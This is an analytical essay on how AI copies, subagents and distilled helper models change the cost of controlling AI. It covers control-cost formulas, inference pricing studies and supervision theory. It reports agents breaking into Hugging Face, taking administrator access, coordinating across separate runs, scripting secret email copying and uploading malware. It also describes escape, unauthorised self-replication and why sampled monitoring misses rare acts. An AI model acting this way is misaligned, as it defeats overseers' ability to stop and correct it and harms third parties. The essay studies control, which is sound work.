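# Whether AI systems that copy themselves or create subordinate systems change the economics of control

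## Copies, subordinate systems and what it costs to control them

Control of an AI system is the ability of the people responsible for it to direct, constrain, correct and stop it. Control takes money, staff time and computing power, and the amount depends partly on how many systems there are. AI systems multiply in ways that other machines do not. A company can run the same trained model thousands of times, some systems can start and instruct others, and developers use large models to make smaller ones. Each of these steps may take fewer resources than monitoring the systems it produces, in which case control requires more resources relative to what the systems can do. The question drew wide public concern in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

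### What there is to copy

Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, the weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original in place. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, notes in its preliminary report that only a handful of actors worldwide have the computing power to train the most powerful models. Once a model is trained, copying its weights does not require that computing power.

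Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and feeding in text. The computing power this takes is called inference compute, as distinct from the compute used for training. Each running session is an instance, or copy. Instances of one model share the same weights, but each has its own instructions and its own record of the session so far. One set of weights in a server's memory can serve many sessions at once, so ten thousand instances do not require ten thousand files. Each instance does use inference compute, and an operator can put that compute toward running more instances or letting one instance work longer on a problem. The UN panel counts letting models work longer among the causes of recent progress.

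A bare model only turns text into more text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions, which let it work as an agent. The panel defines an agent as a system that can plan and act on its own towards goals with the tools it has. According to the United Nations University, the harness lets a model use tools, open files, keep a memory and act across digital environments. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another therefore lies outside the weights, and the same weights can serve as a coding assistant in one harness and a booking clerk in another.

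### Four ways of getting more systems

People use "copy" loosely for several different events. The simplest is an operator running more instances of a model. A company might go from fifty sessions to five hundred, all using the same weights and doing what the company set them to do. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity tests ran hundreds of agent instances in separate sandboxes (closed test environments), and OpenAI expected each to do its task independently.

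An agent may also start other agents, called subagents, and tell them what to do. A coding agent might start one to write tests and another to search the documentation. Subagents may have the same weights as the agent that started them, but their instructions come from a model, and the person who set the original task may never read them.

Unlike copying, making a helper model brings different weights into the system. A helper is a separate, usually smaller model that a person or an agent chooses, fine-tunes or trains to do part of a larger system's work. One common method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of that model's abilities. The new model may behave differently from its parent, and tests of the parent do not establish how. If the maker publishes the weights, it becomes an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware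 can run and change.

Self-replication occurs when an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model with its own instructions, on another machine. It can be authorised, as when researchers ask an agent to copy itself across a test network, but the worrying kind is unauthorised. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home is an operator, and this does not count as self-replication.

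Some cases do not fit these definitions neatly. Suppose a company runs a customer-service model behind software that starts more instances whenever the queue grows. Nobody approves each new instance, but this is still an operator running more instances, because people wrote the rule, set the ceiling and can lower it, and no agent chose to start them. If an agent floods the queue to start more instances and then gives them tasks, those instances are subagents, regardless of which software launched them.

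Suppose an agent built on one company's model passes part of its job to an agent that runs on another company's model. The receiving agent is a subagent, because another agent started and instructed it. It is not a copy, because its weights are different. If the sending agent picked that model for the job, the receiving agent is also a helper model. Both terms can apply because "subagent" describes where the instructions come from and "helper model" describes which weights are running. In this arrangement, control is split between companies. The company whose agent gave the order can read the order, the company that hosts the receiving model can switch it off, and ordinarily neither sees the whole transaction.

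The hardest case to classify is an agent whose instructions and memory files appear under a new account while the weights stay on the provider's servers. If the agent arranged this without permission and the harness now runs on a different machine, it seems right to call it self-replication, since the agent under the new account will behave much as the old one did. Only the agent has been copied, though. The model still runs on the provider's chips, and the provider can stop the new copy by closing its account. If the old account goes inactive as the new one starts up, the number of copies has not risen, and "relocation" would be the better word.

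### What control is and what it consists of

The UN panel addressed control in a September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives the panel's definition of loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop ...". Because the definition requires reliability, an operator who can halt nine runaway sessions in ten does not have control, and neither does one who halted the last incident by luck. The panel therefore holds that stopping the summer's incident does not assure that people can keep agents under control today, though the panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

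Control as defined at the outset is the opposite of this, with "correct" added to the panel's three verbs. Correction matters once there are copies, because stopping one faulty instance achieves little if the next one starts from the same weights and instructions. Somebody has to be able to change those too. On the day the panel released its brief, twenty-two countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to the dpa-AFX news report *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Control also requires insight, if only because nobody can stop a copy that they do not know exists.

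The press often uses a looser definition. The Hindustan Times counts as a loss-of-control incident any case in which an AI system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight so that operators find it difficult to stop, steer or reverse what it does. It cites a rate of 11.3 such incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reports of them. The same article describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. This is bad behaviour, but it does not seem to show that people could not reliably stop the system. The panel's stricter definition is more useful for studying cost because it concerns what the people in charge are able to do, which a count of misdeeds does not measure.

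Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the vocabulary of rogue agents because it draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the design of its environment and the decisions of management. Their objection has merit, and it bears on the economics. Control may fail because it has become too expensive, or because a company could have afforded it and did not buy it. The panel's "immediate lesson" from the summer was that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected, which points towards the second explanation, although the panel is more concerned that training can give agents goals of their own.

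Spending on control covers four activities: supervision, checking, containment and recovery. Supervision means watching agents while they work and deciding what they may do next. Checking means finding out whether a model or its work is as it should be, as when a programmer reads an agent's code before using it or a laboratory tests a model before release. Containment limits what a system can reach, through sandboxes, network rules and narrow permissions. *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, explains that in several of the 2026 incidents an outside firm testing the models had given them internet access by mistake. Recovery includes tracing what happened after a failure, removing the copies and repairing the damage. It is more expensive when the failure is discovered late. Transformer found that detection had taken at least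 several days in the incidents known by early August, and weeks or months in some. The developer doesn't always pay for recovery. When Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package during a test, real systems installed it, and their owners faced a cleanup they had not budgeted for.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes similar distinctions. It has separate headings for verification (whether a system works as specified), secure evaluation infrastructure, and assessing the risk of losing control.

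### How the bill grows

Sorting controls by the quantity that drives their cost helps show how that cost changes as AI systems multiply.

A per-action control has a cost each time a system acts, as when a clerk must approve every payment an agent wants to make. A per-instance control has a cost for each running copy, such as a separate sandbox for every agent. A per-model control has a cost for each trained model, however many copies run from it. The standard example is a laboratory's safety test before release. In a September 2026 declaration, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked for controls of this type, with mandatory testing before release and a legal bar on models that fail. A per-compute control has a cost for each unit of computing power, as when a data centre meters each customer's chip use and cuts off anyone who exceeds a limit.

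The total can be put in one line. Write *A* for the number of actions, *N* for running instances, *M* for distinct models and *C* for inference compute, and let each *k* be the cost of control per unit. Then

*K* = *k*_A·*A* + *k*_N·*N* + *k*_M·*M* + *k*_C·*C*

where *K* is the whole cost of control. Some invented numbers show how differently the terms behave. Ten agents each take 200 actions a day, and a person spends a minute approving each one. That makes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours of human work every day. With a thousand agents it is over 3,300 hours. Now suppose that testing the model before release took 1,000 hours. Spread over ten agents the test comes to 100 hours apiece, and over a thousand agents it comes to one hour apiece. More copies made the approvals a hundred times as expensive in total and left the bill for the test exactly where it was.

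This simplified formula may understate the cost of control because it assumes that each cost rises linearly with the number of agents. If agents can message each other, a supervisor may also have to watch the links between them. The number of possible pairs is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand.

Controls with the same name can be per-model or per-instance, depending on how they are built. The Reserve Bank of India's draft guidance of June 2026, as the Hindustan Times reports it, calls for banks and other regulated firms to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, with a kill switch among the means. One switch serves every instance if it disables the weights at their source, but if engineers must fit and test a switch in each agent's harness, a thousand agents need a thousand switches.

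### Which events are a loss of control over copies

The number of instances alone doesn't determine whether they are under control. A hundred thousand instances that all stop when their operator presses one button are under control, at least in that respect, while a single instance on a stranger's server may not be. An assessment therefore also has to distinguish the kinds of trouble an agent can cause. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, lists four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He says the first two have already happened and the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

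Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, and Sourbut regards the damage, which runs to trillions of dollars a year, as largely manageable because defenders find and patch weaknesses. An agent that breaks in has exceeded a limit that its operator should have enforced, but it need not have copied itself, and the operator may be able to stop it at once. Breaking out is leaving the enclosure that the operator built. An agent can do either without the other. Transformer points out that, among the incidents known by early August 2026, only the one at Hugging Face involved breaking out, since in the rest the agents had internet access from the start. An agent that has broken out but still runs on its operator's chips has escaped constraint, but the operator can still stop it if someone notices.

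Full escape is more serious. The system runs somewhere its developer cannot reach, which for a model means that a copy of its weights has left the developer's systems too. The developer can then neither constrain nor stop it, and has no single way to shut down any further copies it sets up. This loss of control over copies fully meets the panel's definition.

In insider infiltration, by contrast, the system stays on the developer's own machines and works there without authorisation. It is debatable whether this is still hypothetical. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a summit in November 2026 that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, the Hindustan Times reported. dpa-AFX also reported that the agents gained administrator access and that their activity reached an OpenAI research cluster. The disagreement may be about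 duration. A hold on some machines that ends when staff discover it would not leave unauthorised copies running indefinitely on the company's own chips, as a lasting, undetected presence would.

### The argument

The following argument that copying makes control harder to afford is a reconstruction. Several authors supply parts of it, and the remaining steps are those needed for the conclusion to follow.

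1. Once a model exists, running one more copy of it costs little.
2. The cost of supervising agents grows with the number of agents.
3. Copies of one model fail in the same ways, and they can act together.
4. When agents direct other agents, people's direction over the work weakens.
5. Small models carry capabilities outwards, beyond the companies that developed them.
6. AI systems can replicate without permission.
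7. Copies that run without permission could last, and stopping them would be costly.
8. Therefore, control becomes dearer relative to capability.

Premises 1 to 4 concern systems that an operator runs on purpose. If copies are cheap and supervision is not, each new copy adds more to the cost of supervision than to the cost of running the systems. The third premise removes a protection that managers of people usually have, since a hundred employees seldom make the same mistake on the same day. Copies all run from the same weights, so a flaw they share can appear in all of them at once. The most often cited evidence of systems acting together is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents coordinated across runs that were meant to stay separate. The fourth premise adds that some supervised agents will take orders from other agents, so a supervisor who watches only the top of the chain will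 miss most of what people would want to correct.

Premise 5 doesn't require a misbehaving system, since people do the spreading. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports a widespread view that open models trail the closed frontier by three to six months, and notes that users can sometimes strip out their guardrails. He is writing about open models of every size. The premise also depends on the further claim that small models, which run on cheaper hardware, have dangerous abilities too.

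The sixth and seventh premises belong together, since each gives the argument little support alone. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list autonomous replication among the dangerous capabilities of AI, beside deception and power-seeking, and argue that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. The premise makes the stronger claim that systems can do this. Even if they can, a copy that defenders remove within the hour takes them only an hour's work. Control becomes expensive when copies persist, and the usual measure of persistence is the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. The population grows when this number is above 1.

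Whether cheap copying makes control more expensive depends largely on which class of control matters most. If supervision has to happen per action or per instance, cheap copies drive up its cost, as the first two premises require. If per-model controls could provide most of the control needed, each further copy would lower their cost per copy, and cheap copying would point towards the opposite conclusion.

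The conclusion is about the ratio of *K* to some measure of what the systems can do. A company could spend more on control every year without being evidence for the conclusion, as long as the capability of its systems rose faster than the spending. A company with a flat control budget would be evidence for it if each unit of useful work needed more monitoring than before and the company stayed within budget by monitoring less than the work required.

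## The cost of running one more copy

Premise 1 is that once a model exists, one more copy costs little. That depends on the comparison. Running a copy is cheap compared with the training run that produced the model and, for many tasks, compared with paying a person. It looks more expensive if the chips that run it could have been training the next model. The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, while the best models cost more and more to use.

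### Fixed cost and marginal cost

Training an AI model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once. Each additional instance adds a marginal cost, mostly for inference compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Train once, deploy many* (2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the two in GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while a running instance needs a few dozen. When many sessions share those chips, each session costs even less.

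Families and schools spend about two decades raising and training each human worker, and a firm that wants a second lawyer as good as its first has to find someone who has already had that upbringing and training. A developer can spend far more on training one AI model than anyone would spend on educating one person, because the cost is spread across every copy.

The article turns this into a small mathematical model. Let *T* be the compute that a developer spends on training, *I* the compute it spends on running the result, and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output. Running twice as many copies doubles the output, so *f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*)·*I* for some function *g*. The developer can also trade one kind of compute for the other. It can divide its training compute by any factor *x* and keep the same output, provided it multiplies its inference compute by *x*ᶜ. Setting *x* = *T* gives

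*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I*·*T*ᶜ) = *g*(1)·*I*·*T*ᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If so, doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ, or about four. Distillation is one way to trade one for the other, using extra training compute to produce a small model that takes little compute to run. In practice, the trade works only over a few orders of magnitude. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice the work is also optimistic. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on how far research can proceed in parallel may hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

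The effect of an efficiency gain on the cost of control depends on whether the gain makes each copy more productive or cheaper to run. Suppose an operator doubles its chips and runs twice as many copies, each twice as productive. A control applied to each copy then costs twice as much in total while output quadruples, so control becomes cheaper relative to output. If each copy instead does the same work as before on half the compute, the doubled chips can run four times as many copies. Output and the total cost of the control both quadruple, so the ratio between them stays the same. Supervision still becomes a larger share of total spending, because the cost of running each copy has halved and the cost of supervising it has not.

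### Copied minds and falling wages

Hanson (1994) examined the economics of copying workers in *If Uploads Come First*. He imagined that engineers learn to reproduce a human brain in software, piece by piece, before anyone learns to write a human-level AI from scratch. The resulting "upload" would act as the original person did, and copies of it could start work at once, without going through childhood or professional training.

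In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She might accept if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to begin in debt for its own hardware, as long as wages were high enough to repay the loan. Any upload who reasons this way will keep accepting until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the least that one such upload will work for. Many other contract lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of contract lawyers has grown, and a large share of those at work are copies of one person.

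Hanson, an economist, later gave Gizmodo a rule for the wage in any such job, which amounts to

*w* = *h* + *t*/*n* + *e*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, *t* the cost of training a copy for the job, *n* the number of trained copies, and *e* whatever extra reward it takes to bring two suppliers into competition. As *n* grows, the training term shrinks towards nothing. His book *The Age of Em*, which Econlib quotes, accordingly has wages falling to near the full cost of the hardware.

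Current AI models earn no wage and have no say over whether an operator copies them, so the minimum cost of running another copy is the hardware cost from the start. Of Hanson's other terms, only the developer's markup remains. He expected sellers of trained uploads to charge well above marginal cost to recoup the training, as software firms do, and he thought some families of copies would centralise the decision about how many to make. A developer that keeps its weights private already controls that decision. The price a customer pays is therefore an imperfect guide to what a copy costs to run.

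*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) notes that software can be copied quickly and exactly "provided computer hardware is available". Manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as the output of the minds running on it covers the cost, so a small initial population could grow exponentially until something else ran short. If natural resources ran short first, competition could drive wages down to what a machine needs to keep running, which may be less than a human can live on. The paper is mainly about what people might owe to such minds, but it also points out that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest edition. This would help with control, since an operator could withdraw a faulty version everywhere without waiting for its replacement to learn the job.

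### How many copies the training hardware could run

When a training run ends, the chips that performed it are free to run the trained model. In his 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies they might run. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra about the computing power that human-level AI might need, he assumed a model that took 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The compute that trained the model could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compared with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

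He had adjusted both inputs, using a running cost about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate and a training run about ten times the size she expected to be possible by 2036. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether so many new workers could be broadly useful outside certain sectors, and whether people know how to manage hundreds of millions of them arriving within about a year. The doubt about management would also apply to a much smaller number of workers.

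The same calculation works with figures closer to the present, though these are illustrative and do not describe a particular model. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) needs a cluster that performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If an instance uses 10¹² FLOP per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) and writes 50 tokens a second, it needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The cluster could therefore run about 1.2 million instances if it worked as efficiently as in training, or about 120,000 at a tenth of that efficiency.

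Suppose that renting the cluster for those 100 days costs $500 million, which is another invented figure. At the lower count, each instance's share is about $4,200, or $42 a day. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour, $42 pays for less than an hour and a half of attention. Supervising each instance for two hours a day would therefore cost more than running it.

The calculation counts only arithmetic, but chips running a model also spend time moving data between memory and processors and between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the organisation's findings, includes an index designed to account for this. By that index and chip sales data, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times, so counting arithmetic alone would have missed much of the growth. The calculation also leaves out the text an agent reads, which can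 far exceed what it writes, and the extra tokens agents use when they direct one another. However, an agent waiting for a program to finish needs almost no compute, and the chips can serve other users in the meantime.

An instance isn't a worker, either. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that the company had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Elsewhere in the article they use a figure of 7 million and point out that the world's working population is about a hundred times larger. They estimate that a task GPT-5 can do costs $1 to $10. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the compute likely to be available by the compute each copy needs, and the result varies enormously with the compute per copy. If human-level systems need a lot of compute, the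 world just after their arrival looks much as it did before, but if they need little, there could be hundreds of millions of them.

### What has happened to the price

Operators seldom publish what an instance costs them to run, so the evidence on marginal cost comes from the prices that providers charge, usually per million tokens. Researchers track the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study, by Cottier and colleagues, found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

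The price per token can fall while the cost of an answer rises, because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply and the customer pays for all of it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore priced whole benchmarks, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest listed price and estimating how the total changed over time at a constant score. Among models that were the cheapest for their level of performance, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and by a factor of 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for repairing real software was 4.7, but it was based on only 13 data points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all. The rate also varied with ability. On the science questions, the price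 fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-performing band of models and 1.7 for the weakest.

Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and part from competition between sellers. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, reasoning that nobody can charge a large markup on a model that anyone may sell access to. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they found that better algorithms gave about a threefold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts their figure of 3.2 as its main measure of efficiency in running models. It attributes the much larger raw falls partly to developers who train longer, or distil, so that the finished model is cheaper to run. Developers have thus achieved some of the decline in marginal cost by paying a higher fixed cost.

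Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate the market price of a token at constant capability for each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Prices for individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more ability for about the same price, and the constant-capability price did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data do not establish that the price per completed task fell.

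That last result is weaker than it sounds. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. His series cover 14 of the 87 leading models in a rival dataset by Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A September 2026 headline from Epoch AI gives the same rate. Zhu says he cannot test Emberson and Roodman's finding with his data. One of the steepest estimates is per task, so the dispute is not simply between per-token and per-task measures.

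| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall in price each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Token, cheapest model at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completed task | Since 2023 | About 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token at constant capability, all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 times (40%) |

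Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. Zhu's main index covers the whole market, whereas someone who plans to run ten thousand copies looks for the cheapest model that is good enough, which is closer to what the other three track. But when Zhu takes only the cheapest model above a given level of ability, he still finds price falls of about 37% and 57% a year for his two thresholds, far less than tenfold. The studies also cover different months, and the decline may have slowed. Premise 1 requires only that prices fall, as all the central estimates indicate, though on Zhu's figures an operator's budget buys only about two-thirds more tokens of the same quality each year.

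The trend reverses at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at the time on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models are bigger and reason at greater length, which can outweigh a fall in the price per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that the newest abilities come in large part from training models to use longer outputs productively. One more copy of the newest model, running at full capacity, may therefore cost a good deal more than a copy of the newest model did a year ago.

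Running one more copy may still be cheap compared with paying a person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined tasks of the length that leading models complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The models did them for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that percentage had not risen as the tasks got longer. But someone has to check which attempts failed, and for long tasks this cost of control could easily exceed the 3%.

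### When chips are scarce

Chips are in short supply, so the real cost of a copy is the other work the hardware could have done. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises this problem for the scenario in which a developer trains an AI researcher and then runs millions of instances on the same cluster to improve the system, because the developer would also need somewhere to train the next model. The article considers it more reasonable to assume that about 60% of a laboratory's compute goes to serving models. In the illustrative cluster above, running 120,000 instances for 100 days would occupy chips that could have trained another model of the same size in that time. The chips are also expensive. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in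 all of 2023.

The objection is right about the price, but AI models still do not have the cost structure of human workers, because a second copy needs no training. The cost of running it is rent on chips, which rises when others bid for them. In an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman said that a software company can make as many copies as it likes, whereas the amount of hardware depends on how much somebody spends on it. Hardware therefore limits how many copies can run at once, but that limit is rising quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI expected hundreds of millions of agents, said that the hardware under construction could support more of them than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for them.

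Limiting chips is also a means of control, because whoever allots the hardware sets the maximum number of copies that can run on it, however easily the weights can be copied. The owner of the illustrative cluster could use this per-compute control to cut 120,000 instances to 60,000 by withdrawing half the chips, without reading a single session. Karnofsky considered the strongest version, in which people unplug the servers, and thought it would hinder hostile AI systems but would not be very reassuring. He expected a large population of them to find ways to protect themselves, for instance by recruiting people to rent servers for them.

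Whoever owns the chips can withdraw them, and the owner is often not the company that trained the model. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A limit that all three adopted would leave most of the hardware unaffected, and it would not stop copies running on stolen machines.

Limits on copying also create a reason to evade them. In his blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson discusses minimum wages for uploads and restrictions on how many anyone may make. He argued that if a copy costs $10 a year to create and the market pays $100 a year for its work, many people will be tempted to run hidden copies, and finding them could mean continually inspecting every object that might house a computer. He preferred to let the wage fall until hiding copies was no longer profitable. A government that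 capped the number of AI instances would have the same problem. The further the cap held the price of their work above the cost of running them, the more the government would have to spend on inspection.

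## Supervising more agents than people can watch

Premise 2 is that the cost of supervising agents grows with their number. This is clearly true where people approve each action, as in the earlier example of the thousand agents, because more agents produce more actions to review and reviewers don't read any faster. Agents also work through the night and can act faster than anyone can follow. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that highly capable agents will be costly to monitor, especially when they operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that human oversight alone will not be enough.

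The argument's conclusion is about cost relative to capability, so it depends on whether supervision grows faster than the work, at the same rate, or more slowly.

### The economics of supervision

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) gives the classic account of why teams need supervisors. In its example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the day's load, but the weight does not show how much each man lifted, so either can slack while the other bears part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy is a specialist who watches the team and keeps whatever income remains after paying everyone else, which gives that person a reason to watch properly.

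AI agents change this problem because an operator can record every word they write and every command they run, which no foreman could do with two men moving a crate. But the operator doesn't have enough people to read the record. Some of the old difficulty also remains when the work needs expertise. *Governing AI Agents* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that people choose an agent for its specialised knowledge, so the principal (whoever the agent works for) "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

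Limited attention also restricts how many subordinates one supervisor can handle. In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas proposed that this is because a manager has to keep track of the relationships among subordinates as well as each subordinate. By his count, five subordinates involve 100 relationships and six involve 222. Firms deal with the limit by adding layers of supervisors. If each supervisor handles up to ten people, 30,000 workers need 3,000 supervisors, who need 300 of their own, and so on up to one person at the top, for a total of 3,334. Ten times as many workers need 33,334 supervisors. The ratio stays at about one supervisor to nine workers, but the larger firm has an extra layer through which people can lose control of the work.

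On this account, supervision grows in proportion to the number of agents, but its cost relative to running them still rises as agents get cheaper. Suppose a supervisor costs $240 a day and watches ten agents that each cost $42 a day to run, as in the illustrative cluster above. Supervision then costs $24 a day per agent, a little over half the running cost. If the running cost falls to $4.20, supervision costs nearly six times as much as running the agent.

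Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, applies this kind of theory directly to AI. He imagines a system designer who employs *n* identical agents, pays them for results, and sees only a noisy measure of what the whole team has produced. The noise has variance *G*(*n*)σ², where σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement and *G* rises ever more steeply as the team grows. Agents dislike risk, to a degree *r*, and effort costs them more the harder they work, at a rate set by *c*. If each unit of output sells for *q*, the best bonus per unit of measured output is

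*b* = *q* / (1 + *rc*σ²*G*(*n*))

A larger team is harder to measure, so the designer pays a smaller bonus and each agent does less. Beyond some size, adding an agent lowers profit because the weaker incentives lose more than the new agent contributes. If *G*(*n*) = *n*² and *rc*σ² = 0.01, the best team has ten agents, with a bonus of half the selling price. With twenty agents the bonus falls to a fifth of the price, and since profit is proportional to *n* times *b*, the team earns 20% less than the team of ten.

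Ray's main result is that when measurement gets harder, a designer who can choose the team's size should mostly shrink the team, and should change the bonus less than a designer whose team size is fixed. In the example, quadrupling the uncertainty cuts the best team from ten agents to five and leaves the bonus unchanged. The bonus stays exactly constant only when *G* is a power of *n*, although the abstract presents this as a general result.

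Ray then adds a supervisor, possibly an AI system, who can spend resources to reduce the noise. For a given bonus, the supervisor's spending rises with the square root of *G*(*n*). If *G*(*n*) = *n*², spending is proportional to the number of agents, as in the pyramid of managers. Spending would grow faster than the team only if noise grew faster than the square of the team's size. Ray assumes the shape of *G*, reasoning that agents who adapt independently become harder to assess in larger teams, and leaves empirical tests to later work. His model therefore doesn't show whether supervision per agent rises.

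The model also fits current agents only loosely. Ray defends the assumption that machines dislike risk by noting that a run of low payoffs might exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down, but most agents today have no budget. *Monitoring Teams* (2024), a related paper on human workers, finds that an employer should divide workers into monitored groups of equal size and mix those who find effort hard with those who find it easy. Identical copies can't be mixed this way, so the employer would choose only the size of the groups. Both papers concern effort, which an employer can judge from totals, but a single disastrous act may barely change the total.

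### What a sample of actions catches

When reviewers cannot read everything, they can read a sample. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 100 consequential actions a day, such as sending a payment or changing a live system. A thousand reviewers who each check 200 actions a day would cover 200,000 of the 3 million actions, or 6.7%. Checking every action would take 15,000 reviewers, one for every two agents.

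If the actions are chosen at random, and a reviewer always recognises a fault on seeing it, the chance of catching a fault that occurs *m* times is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

where *p* is the share of actions that reviewers check. A single decisive act has a 6.7% chance of turning up in the sample. A fault that agents repeat 50 times that day has about a 97% chance of turning up at least once. If reviewers recognise only half the faults they look at, the figures fall to 3.3% and 82%. Sampling finds repeated faults and misses rare grave ones, and extra reviewers help much less with the rare ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a single act, the company would need 14,250 reviewers.

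If a fault occurs at a steady rate, a company can double its fleet without making the fault harder to catch, even with the same number of reviewers. Fifty occurrences in 3 million actions is a rate of one in 60,000. In a fleet twice the size, the same thousand reviewers cover only 3.3% of actions, but the fault occurs 100 times a day, so the chance of catching it at least once is still about 97%. An opinion poll likewise needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. For such faults, supervision by sampling need not cost more as agents multiply, which contradicts premise 2. However, the fault does more damage per day in the larger fleet until someone acts on the discovery.

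Scale has the opposite effect on grave one-off acts. If each action carries the same small chance of disaster, doubling the number of actions doubles the expected number of disasters, while the same reviewers can check only half as large a share of the actions. Sampling is also less useful with agents than with employees. Employees who could lose their jobs if caught have a reason to behave even when nobody is watching. It is far from clear that today's agents would respond to the threat of inspection in the same way, so the operator may benefit only from the problems that sampling finds.

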